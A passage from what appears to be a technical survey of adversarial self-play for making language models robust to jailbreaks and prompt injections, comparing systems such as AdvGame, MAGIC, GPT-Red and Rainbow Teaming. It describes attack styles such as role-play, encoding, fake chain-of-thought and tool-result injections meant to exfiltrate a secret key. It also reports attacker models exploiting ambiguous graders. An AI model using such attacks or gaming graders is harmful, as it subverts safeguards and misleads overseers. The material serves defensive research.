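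On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame cut attack success from 31.6% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 69.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak. PAIR, which adapts to the model by rewriting prompts, succeeded only 7.2% of the time against AdvGame, compared with 45.0% against the original model and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. GCG, which also adapts to the model but searches for token strings that need not be readable, still succeeded 25.3% of the time. This is unsurprising because AdvGame trains only against natural language.

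The Llama version was less successful. It answered only 69.9% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write hard prompts of this kind, which would have left the defender little practice in answering them.

### Taking turns

*MAGIC* trains two separate models in turn, starting with the defender and switching every 15 steps. That is probably too few steps to find a best response, and each model continues from its previous weights, so the method only approximates iterated best response.

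Because the standard Llama model refused to rewrite harmful requests, *MAGIC* first fine-tunes the attacker on examples. These include 8,800 disguised harmful requests covering 20 strategies, such as role-play, persuasion, encoding and translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning for each request. The attacker later combined strategies, for example by putting a request into a role-play and then translating the whole prompt into French.

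During reinforcement learning, the model in training writes four outputs for each input. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}.$$

Outputs with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. *MAGIC* sets the KL penalty to zero, so the objective does not penalize either model for moving away from its starting point.

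The main result is that attack success on WildGuardTest fell from 36.5% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The defence was much weaker against attackers that could adapt. TAP, which explores a tree of possible rewrites, succeeded 35.6% of the time, down from 63.8%. In X-Teaming's multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack plans worked for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

### The four systems side by side

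All four papers report results on the same three collections of disguised harmful requests for both the original Qwen2.5-7B and the version trained with Self-RedTeam. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in WildJailbreak that the model answered.

| Tested by | Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
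| Liu and colleagues | Original | 27.8% | 86.4% | 30.3% | 99.2% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.1% | 48.9% | 17.9% | 97.9% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Original | 23.4% | 89.7% | 27.9% | 99.2% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 15.6% | 72.6% | 17.8% | 99.2% |
| | Anchored Bipolicy | 15.6% | 75.6% | 16.9% | 98.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 38.6% | 100% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
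| | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 94.4% |
| *MAGIC* | Original | 36.3% | 70.1% | 36.5% | 99.2% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 98.0% |
| | *MAGIC* | 5.5% | 19.8% | 2.3% | 96.8% |

Self-RedTeam's success rate on WildJailbreak ranges from 41.1% to 72.6% across these papers, a wider gap than many of the improvements they report. One likely reason is that the papers used different judges. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard, Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o, and *MAGIC* used Qwen3Guard. *MAGIC* also used Qwen3Guard as the reward in training, which may make its own results look better.

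Comparisons within one paper are safer. AdvGame and *MAGIC* each clearly beat Self-RedTeam under their own judge, but both answer slightly fewer harmless prompts. The table is not enough to rank the two. Under PAIR, the original model started at about 45% in both papers and ended at 7.2% with AdvGame and 25.3% with *MAGIC*. These results favour AdvGame, but the two tests used different software.

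### How much a learning opponent adds

Three of the papers also trained a defender against attacks that did not improve, which shows what the contest itself contributes. These are the attack success rates on WildJailbreak:

| System | Attacks that do not improve | Attacker that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 14B | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| AdvGame, 7B | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| *MAGIC*, 7B | 12.7% | 19.8% |

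The learning attacker helped in the first two cases. In *MAGIC*, the defender that faced a frozen attacker was harder to break but refused more. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it answered 81.2%, compared with 94.5% for the full method. A learning attacker also gets better at making harmless requests look suspicious, so training against one can teach a defender when not to refuse.

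In AdvGame, freezing the attacker mattered less than other design choices. It raised the success rate on HarmBench only from 4.7% to 5.1%. Scoring answers one at a time instead of in pairs raised it to 14.1%, and generating text with the newest weights instead of the averaged copies raised it to 19.9%. So a large improvement over the original model is not in itself evidence that the game between attacker and defender produced it.

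### Signs of cycling and forgetting

A system with no pool also has no payoff table, so it can't estimate exploitability even among the models it has already trained. Developers usually watch the score against the current opponent instead. Liu and colleagues report that their defender's win rate rose steadily as the attacker's success declined, but rock-paper-scissors showed that a player can beat its latest opponent without making any progress. The fixed tests are better evidence, because all four systems improved on attacks from outside their own training, which would be unlikely if their defenders were only cycling through the same strategies.

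A milder form of forgetting remains possible, in which a defender improves overall but loses some of its resistance to older attacks. La Malfa and colleagues tested one 14B run at several points in training. Between steps 100 and 125, attack success fell from 77.9% to 70.6% on WildJailbreak but rose from 8.4% to 9.3% on HarmBench and from 11.9% to 13.1% on WildGuardTest. These increases could reflect forgetting, but at 0.9 and 1.2 percentage points they are small enough that they could also be due to chance.

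One of their 7B runs failed more severely. Between steps 50 and 100, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose from 19.4% to 98.4%, while the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered fell from 90.4% to 3.2%. La Malfa and colleagues say collapsed models typically produced nonsense, such as a string of exclamation marks. This was a breakdown of training rather than a strategic cycle, but it shows why it is useful to keep old versions even if they never serve as opponents.

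AdvGame's experiment without averaged copies of its models is the closest thing to a test of relying on the newest opponent. Removing the copies raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to recent changes and became unstable. However, the averaged copies also wrote the text that each model learned from in its own role. Removing them therefore changed both the opponent and the training text, and either change could have caused the increase.

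Only *MAGIC* played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, using 320 requests from HarmBench. It reports that the attacker improved at first, the defender adapted quickly, and the attacker then found it harder to progress, until the game settled into an equilibrium. It does not mention old attacks coming back. This is the best evidence against serious forgetting in any of these runs, though it covers only one system and one set of requests.

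It also suggests that developers could check for forgetting with a reasonable amount of compute. Ten saved attackers and ten saved defenders make 100 pairings, which comes to 32,000 conversations at 320 requests per pairing. By comparison, *MAGIC*'s training run generated about 51,000 outputs by step 200, with 64 inputs per step and four outputs per input. Training against the whole pool would take more compute, because each model would have to train against many opponents. Self-RedTeam, which uses only the latest opponent, needs a single set of weights and 44–48% more time than training on fixed attacks.

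The evidence for equilibrium is weaker than the evidence on forgetting because, like Ma and colleagues' exploitability figure, it comes only from saved models. The attacker may have stopped improving because its own training could not find new attacks. TAP, a search method outside the game, had a 35.6% success rate against the finished defender. In the zero-sum game that *MAGIC* approximates, no such search would succeed against a defender at the target equilibrium.

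## Training against many opponents at once

*MAGIC* saved attackers and defenders from different stages of training and played them against each other, but never reused them as training opponents. A developer who wants a defender to keep practising against old attacks has to bring back either earlier attackers or the prompts they wrote. A developer can also train a model against several current opponents with different weaknesses. The largest system of this kind is GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, which was trained against a collection of defenders and then supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6.

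### What to store and how often to use it

The simplest population consists of checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. If the defender meets every saved attacker equally often, the meta-strategy is $(1/K,\dots,1/K)$, as in fictitious play. Over a whole run, this rule gives the oldest attackers far more training time than the newest. Suppose one attacker joins the pool at the start of each of ten equal rounds. The first attacker gets all of round 1, half of round 2, a third of round 3 and so on, for a total of

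$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1{10}\approx2.93$$

rounds, or 29% of the training. The tenth gets a tenth of one round, or 1%, although it is probably the strongest. A developer could reserve half of each round for the newest attacker, but no theory fixes that share.

Frozen checkpoints need no updates, but they still generate text, so a pool of ten means running ten models. Small adapters on one shared base model, like those in Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, would reduce the memory needed. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender against each other on prompt injections and keeps a historical population available during training.

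Training several defenders at the same time puts fixed weights on opponents that keep changing. It keeps no record of past opponents, so an old attack stays useful only while at least one current defender is still weak to it. Each extra defender also needs its own updates. If the total number of conversations stays the same, each of nine defenders learns from a ninth of them.

Storing the attacks themselves takes much less space and compute, because prompts are small and no old attacker has to run. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) keeps a bank of adversarial prompts that starts with examples from WildJailbreak and adds new ones the attacker writes during four rounds of training. But a stored prompt can't adapt, whereas a saved attacker writes new text for each request and, if it has access to the defender, can look for a way around the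 latest patch. A defender can pass a replayed prompt just by recognising it.

The meta-strategy for replay is a set of weights on prompts. Equal weights waste training on attacks that stopped working long ago. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, instead favour past failures. One model plays both roles, its exchanges go into an experience pool, and an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule concentrates on cases with low rewards. A standard rule of this type would rank stored attack $i$ by

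$$-\bar r_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the defender's average reward on that attack, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has replayed it, $N$ is the number of replays of all attacks, and $c$ sets how much to favour attacks with few replays.

For example, take $c=1$ and $N=1{,}000$. An attack with an average reward of −0.2 over 100 replays scores about 0.46. A second attack with an average of +0.3 over only four replays scores about 1.01. The program replays the second attack first because four results are weak evidence that the defender has mastered it. If its average is still +0.3 after 40 replays, its score drops to about 0.12 and the first attack takes priority.

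The second term also guards against forgetting. While an attack goes unused, $N$ grows and $n_i$ doesn't, so its score slowly rises until the program tries it again. But such a rule can't distinguish a hard attack from a bad label. If the judge wrongly counts a harmless prompt as harmful, a sensible answer gets a low reward every time, and the program keeps choosing that prompt.

### GPT-Red's training loop

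Wallace and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. That makes it the largest published safety training run. The training includes jailbreaks, direct prompt injections in a user's message, and indirect prompt injections in outside content that an agent reads.

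For an indirect injection, one pass through the loop works like this:

1. The program picks a task and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attacker may write, typically the result of one tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the chosen defender, revises it and submits a final version. The program discards the test runs.
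4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on with its task.
6. It scores both players and updates both models.

The attacker often has more information than an outsider would. After a test, it may get a full record of what the defender did, along with the probability of each token. It can also write code to try many variations at once. But it can change only one tool result or a limited set of unprotected files.

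Scoring invalid attacks zero keeps the attacker within those limits. Otherwise, the easiest way to win would be to edit parts of the conversation that no real attacker controls. For jailbreaks, the program also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user no new information. If a valid attack that fails also earns zero, the attacker gains nothing by submitting an invalid one. But if a failed attack lost the attacker a point, an attacker facing a strong defender would do better to submit something invalid.

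Some attackers in these experiments learned to get past the checks by exploiting ambiguous rules. For instance, when the rule banned Unicode symbols, one attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading code counted the reply as a violation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later version of these tasks with less ambiguity and a grader that is harder to exploit.

Rewards for direct injections are often symmetric, because a program can check whether the defender broke its instructions and declare one player the winner. For indirect injections, the attacker's goal and the defender's task are separate, so the program checks both. Wallace and colleagues don't publish the point values. If each success is worth one point, the rewards are:

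| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | 1 | 0 |
| The attack fails and the defender completes its task | 0 | 1 |
| The attack fails but the defender doesn't complete its task | 0 | 0 |

The last row means the game isn't zero-sum. As in AdvGame, the attacker isn't rewarded for attacks that only confuse the defender, so the defender gets little training against them.

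### Why different defenders produce different attacks

In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often suffered mode collapse. Adding many defenders, especially ones robust to different types of attack, encouraged the attacker to search for each defender's particular weakness. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and found that attacks that succeeded against one did not always work on the other eight.

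The attacker's ability to test the defender first helps explain this, along with the size of the pool. In the earlier game with two attacks and two defences, role-play succeeds 10% of the time against Defence 1 and 70% against Defence 2, while encoded requests succeed 90% and 30% of the time. If the attacker meets each defence equally often but can't tell which one it faces, encoded requests succeed 60% of the time on average and role-play 40%. The attacker should then always send encoded requests, so it would still collapse onto one attack despite having two opponents.

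If it can test first, it should send encoded requests to Defence 1 and role-play to Defence 2, which succeeds 80% of the time on average. In general, with $w_j$ for the share of training against defender $j$ and $M_{ij}$ for the success rate of attack $i$ against it,

$$\sum_j w_j\max_i M_{ij}\;\ge\;\max_i\sum_j w_jM_{ij}.$$

Both sides give the best result an attacker can achieve, but only the left side assumes that it can identify its opponent. The two are equal only if a single attack is best against every defender. So variety helps when the defenders have different weaknesses, whereas training against nine near-copies of one model would not push the attacker to learn more than one attack.

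Testing also changes the role of the meta-strategy. In double oracle, the attacker responds to the whole mixture of defenders, so the best attack depends on the meta-strategy's weights. If the attacker can identify each defender by testing it, the best attack on that defender is the same whatever the weights. The weights then affect only how much the attacker practices against each defender.

A random choice between defences also offers less protection against an attacker that can test the model it is about to face. The equilibrium mixture of Defence 1 and Defence 2 limited a blind attacker to a 50% success rate. An attacker that can test first would succeed $\tfrac13\cdot90+\tfrac23\cdot70\approx77$ percent of the time, so the developer would do better to use Defence 2 alone, which limits the attacker to 70%. The mixture is better than Defence 2 alone only if the developer draws a new model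 between the test and the real attack.

### Progress or cycling

Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on the IH-Challenge tasks to study how training develops. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist the current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early, followed by more complex attacks, including "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own thinking.

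The same dips could appear if attackers were cycling back to old attacks that the defender had forgotten. To test for this, Wallace and colleagues played attackers from different points in training against both earlier and later defenders. Attackers from later in training did better against all of these defenders, with nearly monotonic improvement. In a cycle, a late attacker would lose to some early defender that happened to resist its latest strategy. The contest therefore looks mostly transitive, at least on this task.

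The result shows that the attackers kept their skills, but it is weaker evidence about the defenders. One could test whether a defender had forgotten anything by keeping an early attacker fixed and checking whether its success rate ever rose again against later defenders. An attacker's average performance can also improve while it gets worse at one type of attack.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes: Sol, the largest, then Terra and Luna. OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for its training after GPT-Red's own training had finished, as the company explains in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red. The main results depend on who wrote the attacks:

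| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain (coding) kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted over 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the set |
| Replica of a 2025 prompt injection competition | GPT-Red, testing each attack on the model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded against Sol |
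| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | An attacker trained to specialise in them | Resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| The 2025 competition's original attacks | Humans | Resisted 100%, after correcting one grading error |

The first row has the lowest scores partly because the test was meant to be hard. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use. They show that training on weak attacks gave some protection against stronger ones, though many of the stronger ones still worked.

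The perfect score against human attacks is limited evidence, even though it seems the most independent result, because the attacks were a fixed list that people had written for older models and nobody adapted to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red did adapt its attacks, and it is the stronger attacker on these scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, it found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Part of that lead comes from being able to test attacks on the defender first. GPT-5.5, without any attack training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the defender.

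GPT-Red's results have a different limitation. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red's weights did not change in response. GPT-Red could adjust its text during a test, but it couldn't learn a new general approach to GPT-5.6, as a fresh best response would. The 0.05% and "under 4%" figures are therefore one attacker's success rates, and a newly trained attacker might do better.

The gains were mostly in prompt injection. In multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5, though it considers these results only a rough guide. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. This fits what Nasr and colleagues described in image classifiers, which became robust only to the kinds of attack included in the search.

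GPT-5.6 could have become harder to attack by refusing more legitimate requests or losing general ability. OpenAI tested for both and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

### Later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with a scaled-up version of the same approach, resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose further, from 96.23% to 99.79%, and resistance to its direct injections reached 99.99%. The 96.23% figure matches the 3.77% failure rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives for GPT-5.6 Sol.

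The same system card includes a test using 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan, an outside security company, selected from its 2026 competitions on indirect prompt injection. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 had resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, so that result was a poor predictor of its performance against the 2026 attacks.

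The two sets of results also improved by different amounts. GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. If Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be

$$1-(1-0.270)^{1/15}\approx2.1\%\quad\text{and}\quad1-(1-0.085)^{1/15}\approx0.6\%,$$

which is a fall by a factor of about 3.5. Real attempts aren't independent and the scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a much larger gain against the developer's own attacker than against outside attacks is what one would expect if the defender had partly specialised in resisting that attacker.

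OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks using attackers that had not supplied any training data. One attacker wrote half the prompts in each fixed test set. Others, quite different from the training attackers, adapted their attacks over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. The fixed sets exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI built them from prompts designed to break earlier models. The multi-turn result is better evidence that robustness carried over to new attackers.

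Robustness has not improved evenly since then. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's 99.99% score on direct injections but failed on 2.87% of indirect ones, closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's rate than to Astra's. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's report that jailbreak resistance had regressed in the November models. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the two models refuse high-risk requests. Such a change can stop more attacks but may also turn away more legitimate users.

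### How much the population contributes

GPT-5.6 and Astra differ from their predecessors in many ways, so their scores can't isolate the effect of training GPT-Red against many defenders. In controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker for training a defender: a prompted model with frozen weights, the same kind of model that could also test its attacks, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the defender most robust to held-out direct injections, and did so fastest. This result supports training the attacker, but it doesn't measure the value of a population, because all three conditions could be run with a single defender.

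Another experiment trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender. The attacker got better against that defender but worse against others, and was more prone to mode collapse. Liu and colleagues had found the same with a fixed defender. A single learning opponent was enough to spread their attacks over more tactics, whereas OpenAI found that a single learning defender often wasn't enough. The two groups used very different models and tasks, and neither result gives a general rule for when one opponent is enough.

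The comparison between one defender and many is the closest thing to an ablation of population size. It came from preliminary runs, and Wallace and colleagues describe the outcome but don't give a diversity score or report how robust the resulting defenders were. They also don't report how results change with the number of defenders, for example from three to nine. Czarnecki and colleagues found a critical pool size in simulated games, but nobody has established one for language models.

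An experiment to settle this would hold the total number of conversations fixed and vary only the number of defenders. It would also need a condition with several copies of the same defender, to separate the effect of variety from the effect of numbers. It would then train a new defender on each attacker's output and test it against attacks from other sources, since a more varied attacker is useful only if it leads to a more robust defender.

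The evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of replay. Wang and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms training on static datasets, but it adds both a learning attacker and a pool of past failures, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

### How close this comes to double oracle

GPT-Red's program samples a defender for each exchange, but Wallace and colleagues don't describe solving a payoff table to set the sampling weights. They filled in such a table by playing saved attackers against saved defenders, but used it to check progress. The UCB rule in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* does respond to payoffs, but it uses the rewards of the model in training, whereas an equilibrium would weight each attack by its results against a whole pool of defenders. Of the systems covered so far, only the Gamified Red Teaming Solver is described as using equilibrium weights, and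 its supplement describes equal weights instead.

OpenAI's release cycle resembles double oracle more closely than GPT-Red's internal training loop does. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a collection of past models up to GPT-5.5, then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It had used GPT-Red's predecessors in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's announcement. Each release resembles one round, in which the attacker responds to a pool of defenders and a new defender responds to the latest attacker. The cycle has no equilibrium weights or stopping test, and the next round begins when OpenAI trains another model.

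Equilibrium weights might even make mode collapse more likely. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model. If every other attacker in the pool showed the same pattern, the newest defender would be the best choice against all of them, and the equilibrium of the restricted game would put all its weight on it. The next attacker would then train against a single defender, the setup that often led to mode collapse. Lanctot and colleagues gave every stored policy a minimum share of training to avoid this kind of overfitting. Sampling from a varied set of defenders has a similar effect, but it uses part of the training on models that the developer no longer needs to defend.

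## Pools of strategies written by language models

Training GPT-Red took a great deal of compute. An oracle uses much less if it is a language model that reads about the current opponents and writes the next strategy as text or code, without changing its own weights. Each round then takes some prompts and some test games, so it is practical to compute a payoff table and an equilibrium every round. Three of the systems below work this way, but none of them attacks language models. The systems that do attack language models choose their opponents by simpler rules.

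### Instructions and programs as strategies

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treats a dialogue, such as a negotiation or a debate, as a game. A player's move is an instruction to the language model that writes its next message, for example to take a certain tone. If the list of instructions is fixed, standard solvers can work out how often to use each one. PSRO can also add new instructions to the list in its oracle step, such as to be sycophantic. Gemp and colleagues note that a finite number of these steps cannot explore all of language.

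Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies in Games*, use programs as strategies. Their method, LLM-PSRO, starts with three checkers-playing bots that a language model has written in Python. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every pair of bots plays 1,000 games, which fills in the payoff table.
2. Fictitious play on the table approximates the equilibrium.
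3. The equilibrium becomes a program of its own, the "mixture bot", which draws a bot from the pool before each game with the equilibrium probabilities. The language model sees its full code, including the code of every bot inside it, and has to write a program that beats it.
4. The model writes several candidates. The one with the highest win rate against the mixture bot joins the pool.

A reinforcement learning oracle has to discover how its opponents behave by playing them, whereas this one can read their code.

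Bachrach and colleagues ran five rounds 20 times with CodeLlama 7B, a model from 2023. By the end, the three original bots made up 37.5% of the pool but had only about a quarter of the equilibrium's weight, which they take as a sign that the newer bots were stronger. They probably were, but this could happen even if the model ignored the mixture bot completely. Suppose the bots have a consistent ranking, so that the equilibrium always plays the strongest one. If each new bot is the best of $t$ candidates, the strongest bot in the pool is the best of $3+5t$ programs, and the chance that it is one of the original three is

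$$\frac{3}{3+5t}.$$

With only two candidates per round, the figure is 3/13, or 23%. So the result shows that selection works, but not that the model wrote good responses to its input.

### Code-Space Response Oracles

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps this design and gives the oracle feedback on its attempts. The games are symmetric and zero-sum, so both players share one pool. In each round, the method finds an equilibrium of the restricted game and builds a prompt from the rules of the game, the functions the new program must provide, and a description of the opponents in the equilibrium mixture. The description can be the opponents' source code or a plain-language summary written by the model. To save space, the prompt can omit opponents with little weight or include only the five with the most.

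The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, returns a Python program that can remember earlier moves and adapt during a match. Hennes and colleagues compare three ways of using the model as an oracle:

- In the zero-shot version, the first program joins the pool.
- In linear refinement, the program plays against the mixture. If it loses on average, the model sees the score and tries again, up to ten times.
- AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, keeps several groups of programs and has the model modify the better ones. Each program's score is its average payoff against the mixture.

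Linear refinement sets a low standard, since it accepts a program that only breaks even against the equilibrium mixture. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every program that the equilibrium uses does this, so a copy of one would need no revision, even if a much better response existed. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, keeps searching for higher scores.

The two test games were rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times and 100 hands of Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. In rock-paper-scissors, random play breaks even on average, even against predictable opponents, so a good program has to find patterns without becoming predictable itself. After 20 rounds, Hennes and colleagues tested the final rock-paper-scissors mixtures against 43 outside programs from two competitions. They tested the poker mixtures against a near-equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls and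 a player that always folds.

| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors: average return | Rock-paper-scissors: worst loss | Poker: average return | Poker: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Linear refinement, code of top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Linear refinement, summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Zero-shot, summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
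| Zero-shot, no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

The "worst loss" is the average loss to whichever outside opponent did best.

Every version that was shown its opponents did clearly better than the learned oracle in both games. But that oracle was a weak baseline in rock-paper-scissors, where it lost to one opponent by 423 throws out of 1,000, whereas random play would have roughly broken even. A different learning method, trained by self-play in an earlier study, averaged 164.8 with a worst loss of 16.3, better than any row of the table on both measures. The experiment therefore shows that written programs can beat one standard form of PSRO, but not that they beat learning in general.

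The worst loss also does not measure exploitability in the full game. In poker, all the written mixtures did worst against the near-equilibrium strategy, which plays safely and is not designed to exploit mistakes. An opponent built to exploit the AlphaEvolve mixture might win much more than 4.4.

### What the model got from reading its opponents

The version with no information about its opponents had about the same average return as the zero-shot version with summaries, so most of the model's ability to beat ordinary opponents came from its training. But one opponent beat this version by 614 throws out of 1,000, so reading about opponents mainly protected the programs from very large losses.

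When the model had only one attempt, it did worse when given all the opponents' source code than when given summaries. Its worst loss was 220.9 with the code, compared with 66.7 with summaries. Hennes and colleagues suggest that a large amount of code is hard to respond to in a single pass.

The choice of which opponents to show the model also mattered. With linear refinement and source code, showing the five opponents with the most weight gave a worst loss of 37.7, while showing only those above a minimum weight gave 183.2. Hennes and colleagues think the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the minimum left the model with one opponent to read. Equilibrium weights would pose the same danger for GPT-Red. The pattern reversed when linear refinement used summaries, although those results varied widely between runs.

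AlphaEvolve searched most intensively for a best response. Its worst loss in rock-paper-scissors was the smallest, but its average return was the lowest of the mixtures of model-written programs. The oracle gains nothing by learning to beat weak programs that are no longer in the equilibrium, so a developer who wants a full list of a model's weaknesses needs a different kind of search.

### Archives that select for coverage

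*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a search designed for that purpose. It stores attack prompts in a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role-play, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. The method adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall.

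At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell's risk and style. The program discards the new version if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the defender answers it, and a judge compares this answer with the defender's answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

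The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates don't describe current models. After 2,000 steps of search against Llama 2 7B Chat, 92% of the prompts in the archive worked. Samvelyan and colleagues then built 15 archives, fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. Attack success on these prompts, which had been written for the original model, fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. They expected further rounds of search and fine-tuning to help, but ran only one.

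An archive of this kind and a best-response oracle save different things. Let $f(x)$ measure how well prompt $x$ works against the defender, and let $d(x)$ be its cell. The archive aims to store

$$x_z=\arg\max_{x:\,d(x)=z} f(x)\quad\text{for every cell } z,$$

while a best response is the single prompt that maximises $f$. A perfect archive would contain that prompt too, in one of its cells, along with the best prompt from each of the other 99. In the earlier example with three attacks and three defences, an archive with a cell for each class of attack would have kept A3, which double oracle never added.

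Because the search covers many cells, it spends most of its effort on cells that do not contain the strongest attack. The archive also does not measure how often a capable attacker would use each prompt, and it discards strong attacks that fall in the same cell as a stronger one. If one role-play prompt about fraud succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the archive keeps only the first. After the defender is trained on the first prompt, the second might still work as well as before, and the next search would have to find it again.

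Fixed cells also limit how much the archive can grow. If feature $k$ has $n_k$ categories, the archive can never hold more than

$$\prod_k n_k$$

prompts, which is why Samvelyan and colleagues needed 15 runs to collect 1,500. Once every cell is full, a new prompt can enter only by replacing an old one. The count then stays at 100 whether or not the model could still write new kinds of attack. An eleventh style has no cell of its own, because the program chooses the category before the model writes the prompt. Adding features creates more cells, but someone still has to name the categories in advance.

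A full grid may still contain similar prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues filled all 100 cells both with and without a similarity check. Removing the check raised the success rate to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the search reused effective wording in many cells.

### An archive without fixed cells

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) avoids the limit by using a language model to judge what counts as new. In its main method, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, the model receives some stored programs and a match result, and writes a program meant to differ from the stored ones in an interesting way. If the model judges the program to be new, the method adds it to the archive. Otherwise, the program competes with the most similar stored one, and the archive keeps the better of the two.

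Dharna and colleagues compared this method with three simpler ones. Novelty search keeps new programs regardless of how well they play. The "vanilla" version stores only the latest program for each side, which the model tries to improve. In the open-loop version, the model also writes a new program but is not given the last one's results.

One of the two test games was Gandalf, in which an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a language model. An attack program consists of a prompt and some code that extracts a guess from the reply. The defences have seven levels. Levels 3 and 4 check the model's replies, levels 5 and 6 check the incoming prompts, and level 7 combines all four checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the attacks and GPT-4o mini guarded the password. Both are 2024 models, so the comparison between methods matters more than the rates. These are the median success rates of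 the attackers found:

| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Novelty only | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Latest program only | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Open-loop | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

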